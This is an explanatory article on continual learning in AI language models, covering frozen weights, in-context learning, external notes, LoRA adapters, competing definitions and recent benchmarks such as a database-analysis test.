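# Continual learning in AI systems: whether ordinary jobs need it, and whether superintelligence does

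## How a deployed AI model works and what it keeps between tasks

Continual learning means making lasting improvements from a sequence of experiences without losing too much of one's earlier abilities. People do this routinely at work, but the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly do not, because their developers stop training them before customers start using them. Such a model can use what it worked out during one task in the next only if a person or a piece of software passes that information along.

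### Weights, tokens and training

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple units. The strength of each connection between units is set by a number called a weight, or parameter. The weights and the text the model receives together determine its output. Today's leading models have upwards of a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are fragments of roughly a word, or three to four characters.

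The weights start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer gathers an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, then removes duplicates and filters out harmful content (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training software feeds the model one stretch of this text after another. At each point the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability $p$, the error is $-\log p$, and an optimisation algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error. Over tens of trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and programming languages. Each fact is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, which is why training on something new can damage older abilities (catastrophic forgetting).

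After pretraining, developers adjust the weights further with a smaller amount of more specific material. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raises the probability of answers that human raters prefer. Another uses tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code with tests. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Thinking Machines ran this procedure on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. If a right-or-wrong verdict counts as one bit of information, the run supplied about 320,000 bits, which is very little compared with pretraining, where every token provides a signal. Such training can still change how a model works. In larger experiments of the same kind, the models began to backtrack and check their own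 answers.

### Why the weights stay fixed after release

Then training stops. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, points out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its documentation that it does not update the weights of an existing model; a new version gets a new name. The knowledge a released model has from training therefore extends only to a certain date. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ends in July 2025 and that the model's knowledge is most reliable up to January 2025.

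Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and that human experts have to rebuild them with new data when circumstances change. This is a fair description of the weights, but it leaves out how much a model can do with new text it is given.

It is mathematically possible to keep training a model after release, but there are practical reasons to stop. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) list the cost of training infrastructure, the risk of forgetting, and the need for new evaluation and safety testing with every update. (They work for a company that builds memory software for models with fixed weights, so they have an interest in the point, though it is not controversial.) Transformer adds the problem of hostile users. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, people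 could deliberately teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would gradually erode its original training. Many customers also share one set of weights, so a lesson from one firm would change the model for all the others.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experimental exception, in which a mid-sized model edited some of its own weights and improved at maths. Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

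### One database, two newcomers

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a test built around an undocumented database of Amazon product reviews. The database has ten tables covering three product groups, and its designers made it awkward in the ways that real company databases are. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, such as `vrf` for a verified purchase and `prc` for a price. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other two groups are in dollars. To mislead anyone who looks too quickly, the designers included a column of out-of-date average ratings that covers only 30% of the office products.

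Suppose a firm owns this database, and a new analyst and an AI model both start answering colleagues' questions about it on the same morning.

On day 1, the analyst and the model can both write database queries. The analyst learned how in earlier jobs, and the model's weights encode the query language and much about how other databases are laid out. But neither could have known in advance what `vrf` stands for in this database. When a colleague asks how many verified purchases there are in Electronics, both have to spend a while listing tables and looking at sample rows before they can write the one query that answers the question.

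By the end of the session, the analyst and the model have each answered twenty questions and need to explore the database far less. The analyst remembers most of what she found. The model's weights haven't changed, but its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, now contains every query and result. While the session lasts, this record of the database is more exact than the analyst's. Each call to the model is independent of the last, so the software around it resends the whole conversation with every request, and the model processes all of it with the same weights. Improvement that comes only from information in the context is called in-context learning.

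When the session ends, the analyst keeps what she has learned, but the model starts its next session with an empty context. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

By day 100 the firm has reorganised the database, as Asawa and colleagues do without warning after question 20 of their 40. Electronics has a new column with updated prices, but the old price column remains. One table now has the suffix `_legacy` and fewer rows, and a new table has replaced it. The analyst was there when this happened, so she knows which price column to use and probably whom to ask when a number looks wrong. A model that has carried nothing over has to work out `vrf` again, as it did on day 1, though it has no outdated beliefs to correct. A model with a file of notes from the first week can skip exploring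 the database, but its notes may send it to the old price column. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a later study that uses the same database, treats the reorganisation as a test of whether a system can repair notes that used to be correct.

Asawa and colleagues measured how much experience helps an AI system. Their test has 40 questions, and a system may run up to 15 exploratory queries on each. A correct answer scores one minus the fraction of that allowance used, and a wrong answer scores zero, so the maximum total is 40. The best performer was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one continuous conversation. It averaged 22.05 over five runs, 13.85 points more than when it answered every question from a fresh start, which puts the fresh-start score at about 8.2. Experience therefore added more points than the system earned without it. The remaining 18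 points are harder to interpret, because a perfect score would require answering even the first question without any exploratory queries, which no newcomer could do reliably. The 40 questions also provide much less experience than a hundred days would.

### Four ways for experience to reach later work

What the model found out about the database on day 1 can affect its work on day 100 by four routes.

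The simplest way to retain the early discoveries is to keep the session open, so that they stay in the current context. Flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*. But months of query results will fill any context window, and Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that more context "isn't automatically better" even when it fits. For long sessions, the company recommends compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter version, so any details left out are lost from the context.

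An external memory stores notes, files or database entries outside the model. The system writes them during or after a task and later reads the relevant ones back into the model's context. Chatbots that seem to remember their users work this way. In the system that Tablan and colleagues describe, the model reviews each task when it ends and writes down one rule, such as "when this situation arises, do that", which it can search for in later tasks. For the database, a rule might be "when a question concerns Electronics prices, divide by 100". The weights never change, and anyone at the firm can open the file, correct it or delete it. The method depends on someone or something writing down the right lesson, and on the model finding it when it is needed.

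A weight update for one customer stores the lesson in the network itself. The firm collects examples, such as past questions with the queries that answered them correctly, and trains the model further on them. Afterwards the model can produce `vrf` in the right place with no note in its context. When the database changes, the firm has to collect new examples and train again.

Retraining a trillion weights for each customer would be absurdly expensive, so in practice this often means training a small adapter. The leading method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and adds a correction to it:

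$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $B$ is a tall, thin matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The product of $B$ and $A$ is the same size as $W$, but the two matrices contain far fewer numbers. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows (a rank of 8), together they hold 65,536, or one 256th as many. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. One server can keep a single copy of the base model in memory along with many customers' adapters, and Google already lets business customers tune its Gemini models this way. Thinking Machines found that adapters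 learn as well as full retraining does on small and medium-sized datasets, but fall behind when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. An adapter could easily hold a database's conventions. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, and doubts that any number of them would turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

The remaining route is for the developer to train a new general model and retire the old one. Asawa and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6, for example, and Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists Sonnet 5.5. The developer can retrain on everything the model had already learned plus the new material, or continue from existing weights and blend older data in with the new. An article in Transformer mentions blending but describes such an update as full retraining, which overstates it somewhat. Either way, the process is slow and serves all customers at once. The training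 is unlikely to include one firm's column names, and the firm would probably object if it did. More general improvements could carry over, such as a better habit of checking units before adding up prices, if the developer trains the new model on many tasks of that sort.

### Two separate questions

Does an AI system have to learn on the job to do an ordinary job competently? Competence here means doing an existing occupation's work, over months, about as well as a competent employee. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the best-known proponent of the view that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, and has called it a "huge huge problem".

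Does a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, need to keep learning after its release?

Even if ordinary jobs need continual learning, superintelligence might not, and vice versa, because the two questions depend on different things. Much of what an employee learns is specific to one firm's database, customers and habits, and often a colleague already knows it and could write it down. Whether a model with fixed weights can do the job then depends on how much of this knowledge fits into notes, and how well the model uses them. A superintelligence would also have to work on problems that nobody has solved yet, so no colleague could supply the answer. But it need not be a single model. A series of models, each with fixed weights and each trained partly on the discoveries of the one before, might reach superintelligence with all of the lasting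 learning taking place between releases. People also disagree about whether "superintelligence" refers to what a system can already do or to what it can learn, and defining it by what it can learn partly decides in advance whether it needs continual learning.

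## What counts as continual learning

The meaning of "continual learning" is equally unsettled. One definition counts the model that keeps notes on the firm's database as a continual learner. Another excludes it because its weights never change, and a third excludes it because it learns more slowly and less flexibly than the analyst.

### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

The classical definition comes from research on neural networks that learn one task after another. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting as early as 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper presenting a test for AI agents. Work in the 1990s added the goal that earlier learning should make later learning easier.

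*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, gives the usual formal definition of continual learning. A model with weights $\theta$ receives tasks $1, 2, \ldots, T$ in order and must adapt to each one while "retaining satisfactory performance on all previously learned tasks".

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses two standard measures of success. Let $A_j(i)$ be the model's accuracy on task $j$ after it has trained on the first $i$ of $K$ tasks, with $A_j(0)$ its accuracy before any of this training. Then

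$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\bigl[A_j(K)-A_j(j)\bigr]$$

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\bigl[A_j(j-1)-A_j(0)\bigr]$$

Suppose a developer trains a model on legal questions and then on medical ones. The model scores 80% on the legal questions right after the legal training, but only 65% after the medical training. This drop is catastrophic forgetting, and the model's backward transfer is −15 percentage points. The legal training also raised the model's score on the medical questions from 20% to 30% before the medical training began, so its forward transfer is +10 points.

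A learner sometimes ought to forget, although the classical definition treats forgetting as damage. When the firm moved its Electronics prices to a new column, the analyst was right to stop using the old one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls the failure to drop outdated knowledge "catastrophic memorizing". To test for it, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. They trained models on facts that had changed between copies and used facts that had stayed the same to check for damage. If a test mixes the two kinds of fact, a model that correctly drops an outdated one appears to have been damaged.

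### Getting better with experience, by any means

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems. One thing that has certainly changed is that language models now improve through in-context learning, with no training at all. The functional definition makes room for this. It covers any improvement from experience, wherever the lesson ends up. *Continual Learning Exam* writes it as

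$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the weights, $s_n$ for whatever the system keeps outside them (notes, saved procedures, old conversations), and $e_n$ for its latest experience. $U_n$ is the process that turns this experience into changes to $\theta$ or $s$. In a frozen model $\theta$ stays the same and only $s$ changes. Classical continual learning fits the same equation, with most of the change in $\theta$.

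A good score doesn't show that a system has learned from experience, because it may have been good to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system on the same tasks twice in *Continual Learning Bench*, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start every time. If $r$ is the average score, the gain is

$$g = r_{\text{with state}} - r_{\text{without state}}$$

"State" means everything the system has kept from earlier tasks. Because different tests have different scales, Asawa and colleagues also divide the gain by the room the system had for improvement:

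$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with state}} - r_{\text{without state}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without state}}}$$

If a system scores 0.40 without state and 0.55 with it, and the highest possible score is 1.0, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a normalised gain of 25%. In the database test from the previous section, Claude Code gained 13.85 of the roughly 31.8 points it was missing from a fresh start, a normalised gain of 43.6%.

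A stronger system might score 0.90 both with and without state. It would easily beat the first system, and a firm choosing between them should probably buy it, but it would have learned nothing from its experience. Real systems can also score the same after learning different amounts. Asawa and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, which kept its whole conversation in context, and GPT-5.4 with a notepad. Both scored 8.0% on a scale from GPT-5.4's performance without experience to a perfect score. Gemini's normalised gain was 16.4% and GPT-5.4's was 7.8%, so Gemini had learned about twice as much, from a lower starting point.

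A rising score can also mislead, since the later tasks may be easier. Comparing two runs on the same task removes this problem because the difficulty is the same for both.

*Continual Learning Exam* shows why such a comparison is needed. It has 120 series of five work assignments, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments. The paper presents this as evidence that learning from experience is hard for current systems. That may be true, but the raw completion rate could also be low because the assignments are difficult, and an agent that fails the first one forfeits the other four. In a separate comparison, giving agents feedback and a second attempt after each failure raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This measures how much agents benefit from correcting their work, and only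 indirectly what they carry over from one assignment to the next.

Gain has weaknesses of its own. When a system has little room left, small accidents look like large effects: a rise from 0.95 to 0.96 is a normalised gain of 20%. The measure also ignores any older abilities that the system lost along the way, and gives full credit for improvement within one long conversation that vanishes when the conversation ends. Testing for lasting improvement would mean closing the session between tasks, and adding a check like backward transfer. (Gain can also be negative, if the system's notes are wrong and it trusts them.)

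### Learning as a person does

Dupoux and colleagues use a much more demanding standard. Their example of a learner is a child with a new toy, who might play with it at random, copy a friend, follow a parent's instructions or stop and daydream about it. The child switches between these ways of learning without anyone arranging it. They describe learning in AI as "outsourced" to human experts, who choose the data, decide which kind of training comes when, and check whether it worked. They propose comparing how fast people and machines learn, for example by counting the attempts each needs to master an unfamiliar video game. They also suspect that fully autonomous learners are decades away, though they didn't test this.

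In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel applies a similar standard to office work. He imagines hiring an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as deeply as a human editor would. He gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn this easily and quickly on the job in any white-collar work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds that AI companies are paying to train models to use web browsers and Excel before release, which he thinks makes little sense if a human-like learner is close. It could still make sense, because a developer might prefer to teach Excel once rather than have every copy of the model learn it separately.

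The demanding definition combines speed, breadth and independence, and a system could have one of these without the others. *Continual Learning Exam* divides independence into five tiers. In the first, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when. In the second, the agent makes these decisions itself within one family of tasks, and in the third it does so in unfamiliar fields. In the fourth, it designs its own investigations of a problem it is given, and in the fifth it also chooses the problems. The paper places current products such as Codex and Claude Cowork in the first tier, with signs of the second.

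Learning like a person is a different requirement from doing a job as well as a person. An AI editor that started the job knowing more than any human editor might be good enough at it even if it learned more slowly than a person would.

### Changing definitions in the middle of an argument

Dupoux and colleagues' claim that deployed models learn next to nothing is about weights and independent learning. It is compatible with the normalised gain of 25.4% that Asawa and colleagues measured in their best system, because that gain is in performance, whatever produced it.

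Patel's essay in the Dwarkesh Podcast uses more than one definition of continual learning. He complains that models "don't get better over time the way a human would", which is a demanding standard. Then he writes that users are "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box", which would mean that models have no functional learning at all. His own experience contradicts this second claim. When he writes an essay with a model, its early suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself it starts to make good ones. He objects that the model loses this understanding of his style when the session ends, which is a real defect but a narrower one than being unable to improve.

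Some of the replies have the same trouble. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. A reader commenting at Interconnects, the newsletter behind that post, tried to reconcile the two writers by taking Patel to mean adjustments to the weights. But Patel's forecast for 2032 has no condition about weights. It is about how easily and quickly an AI learns on the job, and if excellent notes achieved that, he would presumably have to accept them. (He doubts that they could.)

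*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* is a careful paper, but it uses the word "learning" inconsistently. It defines continual learning as growing competence in a changing world, and explicitly allows a system to achieve this by editing its prompt. But after finding that prompt edits alone fell short in most of its tests, it describes the result as "calling for actual learning", by which it means changing the weights. Its experiments, on a model with only 8 billion weights, help show which methods work better, but they can't settle whether edited prompts count as learning, and the paper's definition already includes them.

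### Recall, sample efficiency, generalisation and retraining

Learning from a fact takes more than remembering it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the path from experience to improvement into preservation, access, utilisation and effect. For example, a system that has noted that Electronics prices are in cents has to keep the note, find it when a price question comes up, use it in the query, and give a better answer as a result. Many memory tests consist of questions about a system's past conversations, so they cover little more than preservation and access. A system could pass them and still fail to use the note, reporting a $20 cable as costing $2,000.

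Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for each example or attempt, and it can increase without continual learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite a robotics method that cut the number of real-world attempts needed to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000, though the robot still stopped learning once it was in use. Their example of continual learning without high sample efficiency is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. Its developer keeps retraining it on users' reactions, but because it handles over 400 million requests a day, it can improve while learning very little from each.

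The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in a comment on Patel's 2025 essay that sample efficiency accounts for much of the gap between people and machines. He says people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Reinforcement learning can do the same, but current AI systems learn less from each adjustment and are worse at judging their own results. If he is right, the difference is one of degree, and ordinary progress could close it.

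Generalisation is how far an ability extends beyond the examples that produced it. A frozen model can be very good at this, as Sonnet 4.6 was when it wrote queries for a database it had never seen. For a continual learner, the relevant measure is how far each new lesson generalises. Experience with the reviews database might help only with more questions about the same database (a returning task), or it might also help with a kind of work the system has never done, such as forecasting sales (an unseen task). An average gain doesn't show which is true unless the test includes both kinds of task.

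Scheduled retraining is the hardest to distinguish from continual learning, since it can produce lasting improvement and preserve old abilities. Behdin and colleagues start from Abel and colleagues' (2023) definition, under which a problem calls for continual learning if "the best agents never stop learning". A program that already plays perfect checkers has nothing left to learn. But most real settings keep changing, so a fixed system repeatedly gets worse until someone retrains it, then recovers. Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to learn, and that it can count as continual if the system itself decides when and how to do it.

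Their own best example, Cursor Tab, is doubtful by that test. Its developer deploys a model, collects data and trains an update in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, which looks a lot like scheduled retraining at very short intervals. The speed clearly has practical value, and the company reported a 28% higher acceptance rate with 21% fewer suggestions. But if speed is what matters, it's hard to see why the system should also have to trigger the update itself.

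### Three hard cases

Suppose the analyst can no longer form new memories, including physical skills, but keeps a perfect diary of her work and reads it every morning. She has still learned by the functional definition, though not by the classical one applied to her brain. She can say at once what `vrf` means if she has the diary, but would have to rediscover it if she lost the diary. The improvement therefore belongs to her and the diary together, although a colleague waiting for a sales figure would hardly care whether the knowledge was in her brain or on the page.

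She has trouble meeting the demanding definition. After a month she can read the whole diary before work, but after five years reading it would take the whole working day. She would then need an index or a summary, and how well she learns would depend on finding the right page. Some things may not improve however good the diary is, such as the ease that comes from handling a hundred difficult phone calls.

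Patel's 2025 essay gives a harsher version. A student tries to play the saxophone, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched a saxophone. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for a third student. Patel says that no child would learn this way, and that users have no other way to teach language models.

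He is surely right about the saxophone, though the tenth student would probably make a slightly better first sound than one with no notes, so the notes do produce some functional gain. The method fails because each student is a beginner, gets only one attempt, and has to learn a physical skill that is hard to convey in words. A language model can make many attempts within one session, and it begins every session with the same considerable abilities. It is closer to an accomplished musician with amnesia who reads notes before each concert. A note such as "the second chorus is in a different key" could be enough for her. The saxophone case is therefore a good argument that notes can't convey every kind of skill, but it does little to show that they can't convey what a database analyst needs to know.

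In the last case, a developer replaces its model on the first of every month with one trained on the previous model's logs. If each new model keeps the old one's abilities, this is continual learning in the classical sense. Whether it counts in the functional sense depends on what one measures. The weights do not improve during March, but the product that customers use may be much better in December than in January. Some of that gain may come from better training in general, so measuring the effect of the logs would require comparing the December model with one trained in the same way but without them. The arrangement is too slow to meet the demanding standard, because a mistake made on the 2nd can go uncorrected for four weeks.

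Shortening the interval weakens this last objection. In a comment on Patel's essay, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, describes how developers might add a training run every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. He calls this "janky" and expects something more elegant to replace it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* notes that training each new model from scratch is increasingly expensive, while training the same model repeatedly risks catastrophic forgetting. There is no obvious point between monthly and hourly updates at which continual learning begins.

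### One instance, many copies or a line of models

The monthly replacement is puzzling partly because "the model" can mean different things. One is a running instance, such as the session in which the model answered twenty questions about the database. A running instance learns through its context, and one measures its gain by comparing it with an instance with an empty context.

A developer may also run many copies of the same model at once. If the copies share a file of notes or an update to their common weights, one that has never worked with the database can interpret `vrf` correctly from the start. The learner in this case is the pool of copies, and its gain is how much better a copy performs with the others' experience than with only its own. Patel expects this kind of pooling to be a major advantage of AI over human workers.

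A series of models can learn even if no individual model learns after release. The series gains whatever improvement in a new model comes from earlier models' data or discoveries. It might also get better at learning, for instance if one model invents a better training method for the next. *Continual Learning Exam* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for getting better at learning, to distinguish it from knowing more about particular tasks.

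Whether a system seems to learn can depend on which of these one means. A single instance might forget a customer's preferences every evening while successive releases of the model improve every few months. The customer could then reasonably complain that the AI never learns, even though a forecaster comparing the releases could reasonably say that it is learning fast.

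## Learning from context and written notes

In-context learning works through a mechanism called attention. For every token in the context, each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key works like an index entry, and the value like the content filed under it. When the model processes a new token, it computes a third list, a query, compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens, and blends their values according to how well the keys match:

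$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of each key. The weights fix how the model computes these lists, but the output also depends on the context. If an earlier result showed a $20 cable with a `prc` of 2000, that result can influence the next query about Electronics prices, and the model may divide by 100 without anyone telling it to.

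In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive recalls giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas. The model had never seen the list, but it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data, though not very well. Amodei says in-context learning is real learning, somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

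This kind of improvement can go on for hours. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed research group gave five models twelve hours in each of 134 environments and found that the average score closely followed a simple curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8 the fitted values were 55 points, 0.8 hours and 0.93, which give about 30 points after one hour and 51 after twelve. GLM 5.1 had the highest ceiling, 63 points, but its curve reaches only about 38 by the twelfth hour, so that ceiling is a projection well beyond the data. The curves also mix learning with the benefit of having more time to try things.

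### How much fits in a context window

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel notes that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed at roughly that size for two years. Anthropic's flagship models now accept a million tokens.

An employee who reads, writes and hears 20,000 words each working day would take in 2.5 million words in six months, or about 125 working days. A word is usually a little more than one token, so a record of those words would run to over 3 million tokens and would fill a million-token window after seven or eight weeks.

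Longer windows are possible, but they take up a great deal of memory. The server normally keeps the key and value of every token in every layer, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. This store is called the KV cache. Its size per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The factor of 2 is there because the server stores both a key and a value. Heads are copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel within a layer. As another example, a model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128, and 2 bytes per number uses 245,760 bytes, or about 246 KB, for each token. A million tokens take 246 GB for a single conversation, and the employee's six months would take about 800 GB.

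Newer designs shrink the cache in several ways. Many models let several query heads share a key-value head, as the illustration already assumes. If the same model had 64 heads with separate keys and values, a million tokens would need about 2 TB. Storing each number in one byte rather than two cuts the memory in half. DeepSeek's models store keys and values in a compressed form, and in Google's Gemma models most layers attend only to recent tokens. If 50 of the 60 layers kept just the latest thousand tokens, the cache for a million tokens would shrink to about 41 GB, but the model would rely on the other ten layers to retrieve anything older.

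Amodei describes longer contexts as an engineering problem. When Patel asks him why models seem to get worse as their contexts fill up, he suggests that a developer may have trained a model on short contexts and then offered it with a long one. Even if he is right, a model with a large window may not use all of it well. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test on a ten-task version of EdgeBench in which the model Qwen3.6-27B had a budget of 128,000 tokens. The model stopped improving within two hours when it ran with basic software, but kept improving for all twelve hours with any of three methods for managing its context.

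### Turning experience into notes

Months of work won't fit in a context window, so a system has to keep a shorter record of its experience. It records what happened, selects what to keep, compresses it, retrieves the relevant parts later, and revises them when they become wrong. Important information can be lost at any of these steps.

In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, the model can't save a note in the middle of a conversation, because it might be confidently wrong. It writes the note afterwards, once it has been told whether the task succeeded. If the task failed and nobody supplied the right answer, the model may write down only what to avoid. These rules keep many errors out, but the note can contain only what reached the model as text. The analyst might notice her manager hesitate before approving a figure, but a written record of the meeting would probably leave that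 out.

Selecting what to keep is difficult because a detail's importance often shows only later. Tablan and colleagues' software rejects low-value notes and merges duplicates. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (Pattichis and Dovrolis, 2026) proposes a design called Memini, which keeps information that recurs. Memini links concepts that appear in the same document and gives each link a fast strength and a slow one. The fast strength jumps each time the concepts appear together and soon fades. The slow strength rises only while the fast one stays high, and then helps sustain it, so links last only if they keep recurring. Pattichis and Dovrolis present this as an early concept and haven't yet tested it on real tasks. It would suit facts that come up every week, but it would presumably lose a rule that matters once a year, such as how to close the annual accounts.

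Compression causes the best-known failure. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes finding a hard-won optimisation for a program with Claude Code. After he ran `/compact` to summarise the session, Claude Code would often undo the optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it. The improved code was still in the files, but without the reason, code like that can look needlessly complex.

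In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that this is very annoying but claims there are obvious fixes. One would be to write the reason in a comment beside the code, where the summary can't remove it. This should work for the optimisation, but only if someone realises at the time that the reason will matter. Patel also expects summaries to be more brittle outside software, where less of the work is text. Mowshowitz recommends supplying a curated set of earlier rewrites to address Patel's complaint about losing a model's grasp of his writing style. This is a good suggestion because examples can preserve things about style that nobody has managed to put into a rule, although they take up more of the context.

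It is less clear how much summaries lose in general. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and dropped restrictions on the model's behavior without warning. Even small losses become serious when compaction is repeated. If each round kept 90% of the important details, about 35% would remain after ten rounds.

An agent also has to apply each note to the tasks it helps with and not to others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, measured how much this matters. Their agent repaired faulty programs from nine families, such as programs that mishandle boundaries or put items in the wrong order. After each round, it could rewrite a 360-character instruction to itself, and it kept the new version only if tests showed an improvement. Using saved results from the same runs, the researchers compared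 applying the new instruction to every task with applying it only to the family that had produced it. The average score was 0.713 when the instruction was applied to every task and 0.816 when it was applied only to its own family. An agent that never learned anything scored 0.775, which was better than applying the instruction everywhere. In 27 further runs, the targeted version again scored higher, by 0.063 over sharing and 0.055 over not learning. Each task came with a label naming its family, an advantage that an agent answering colleagues' questions would not have.

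Notes need revising because correct ones can become wrong. Tablan and colleagues instruct their model never to contradict or weaken a rule marked as verified, and to save any conflicting experience as a separate note. This protects good rules from the model's mistakes. But when a policy changes, the outdated rule remains alongside a note that contradicts it, at least until the software's clean-up process reconciles them.

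### The cost of a growing memory

Even a good collection of notes becomes expensive if the model reads all of it for every task. Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, work out how fast the cost grows. If each task adds $B$ tokens of notes, the collection contains $NB$ tokens after $N$ tasks. The model has read it again at every task, so the total reading along the way is

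$$B + 2B + \dots + (N-1)B = \frac{BN(N-1)}{2}$$

If a model writes a 200-token note after each task and rereads all its notes before the next one, then after 500 tasks its notes total 100,000 tokens and it has read about 25 million tokens of notes. If it instead retrieves at most $K$ notes, each at most $B$ tokens long, it reads at most $KB$ tokens of notes per task, however many it has stored.

Farhat and colleagues built GraphMemory on this principle. It links related notes and loads a small connected group of them, though the model still reads a slowly growing index of all the notes. They compared it with Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which keeps lessons in one shared playbook. On a test of financial formulas, building GraphMemory's notes with Claude Haiku 4.5 took about 20 million tokens and $24, while ACE took 131 million tokens and $157. Accuracy rose from 70% to 81% with GraphMemory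 and to 85% with ACE.

On a second financial test, GraphMemory was again far cheaper than ACE, but it left the model's score at 75%, where it had started, while ACE raised it to 78%. But Farhat and colleagues had to cap ACE's playbook at 80,000 tokens to fit Haiku's context window, and ACE's accuracy levelled off or fell as the playbook approached the cap. When they tried the second test with a different model on a 48 GB graphics card, ACE's context grew until the card ran out of memory.

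### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues' June 2026 benchmark is the most thorough comparison of these methods so far. (*CL-bench* is a different test, which according to *Continual Learning Exam* measures how well models apply new knowledge supplied in their context.) Each of its six tasks is a series of related problems with a hidden structure that a system can't know beforehand but can discover as it works. Two or three experts in each field checked that the task was realistic and that experience should help. Most of the tasks also change, or appear to change, partway through.

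The table's last column shows the normalised gain of the leading system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. These gains are calculated from the totals Asawa and colleagues report for each task.

| Task | Problems | Hidden structure | What changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | 13 channels, many of them silent for long periods | More channels become active after scans 30 and 60 | 24% |
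| Fixing code | 19 bugs | Where the main code is and how to run its tests | A second project replaces the first after bug 9 | 23% |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets | Factors that predict survival in a fictional disease | Five studies measure different things in biased samples | 7% |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Column names, units and misleading data | The database is reorganised after question 20 | 25% |
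| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times, twice to an earlier one | 3% |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects across three shops | The visible shop rotates and irrelevant columns appear | 71% |

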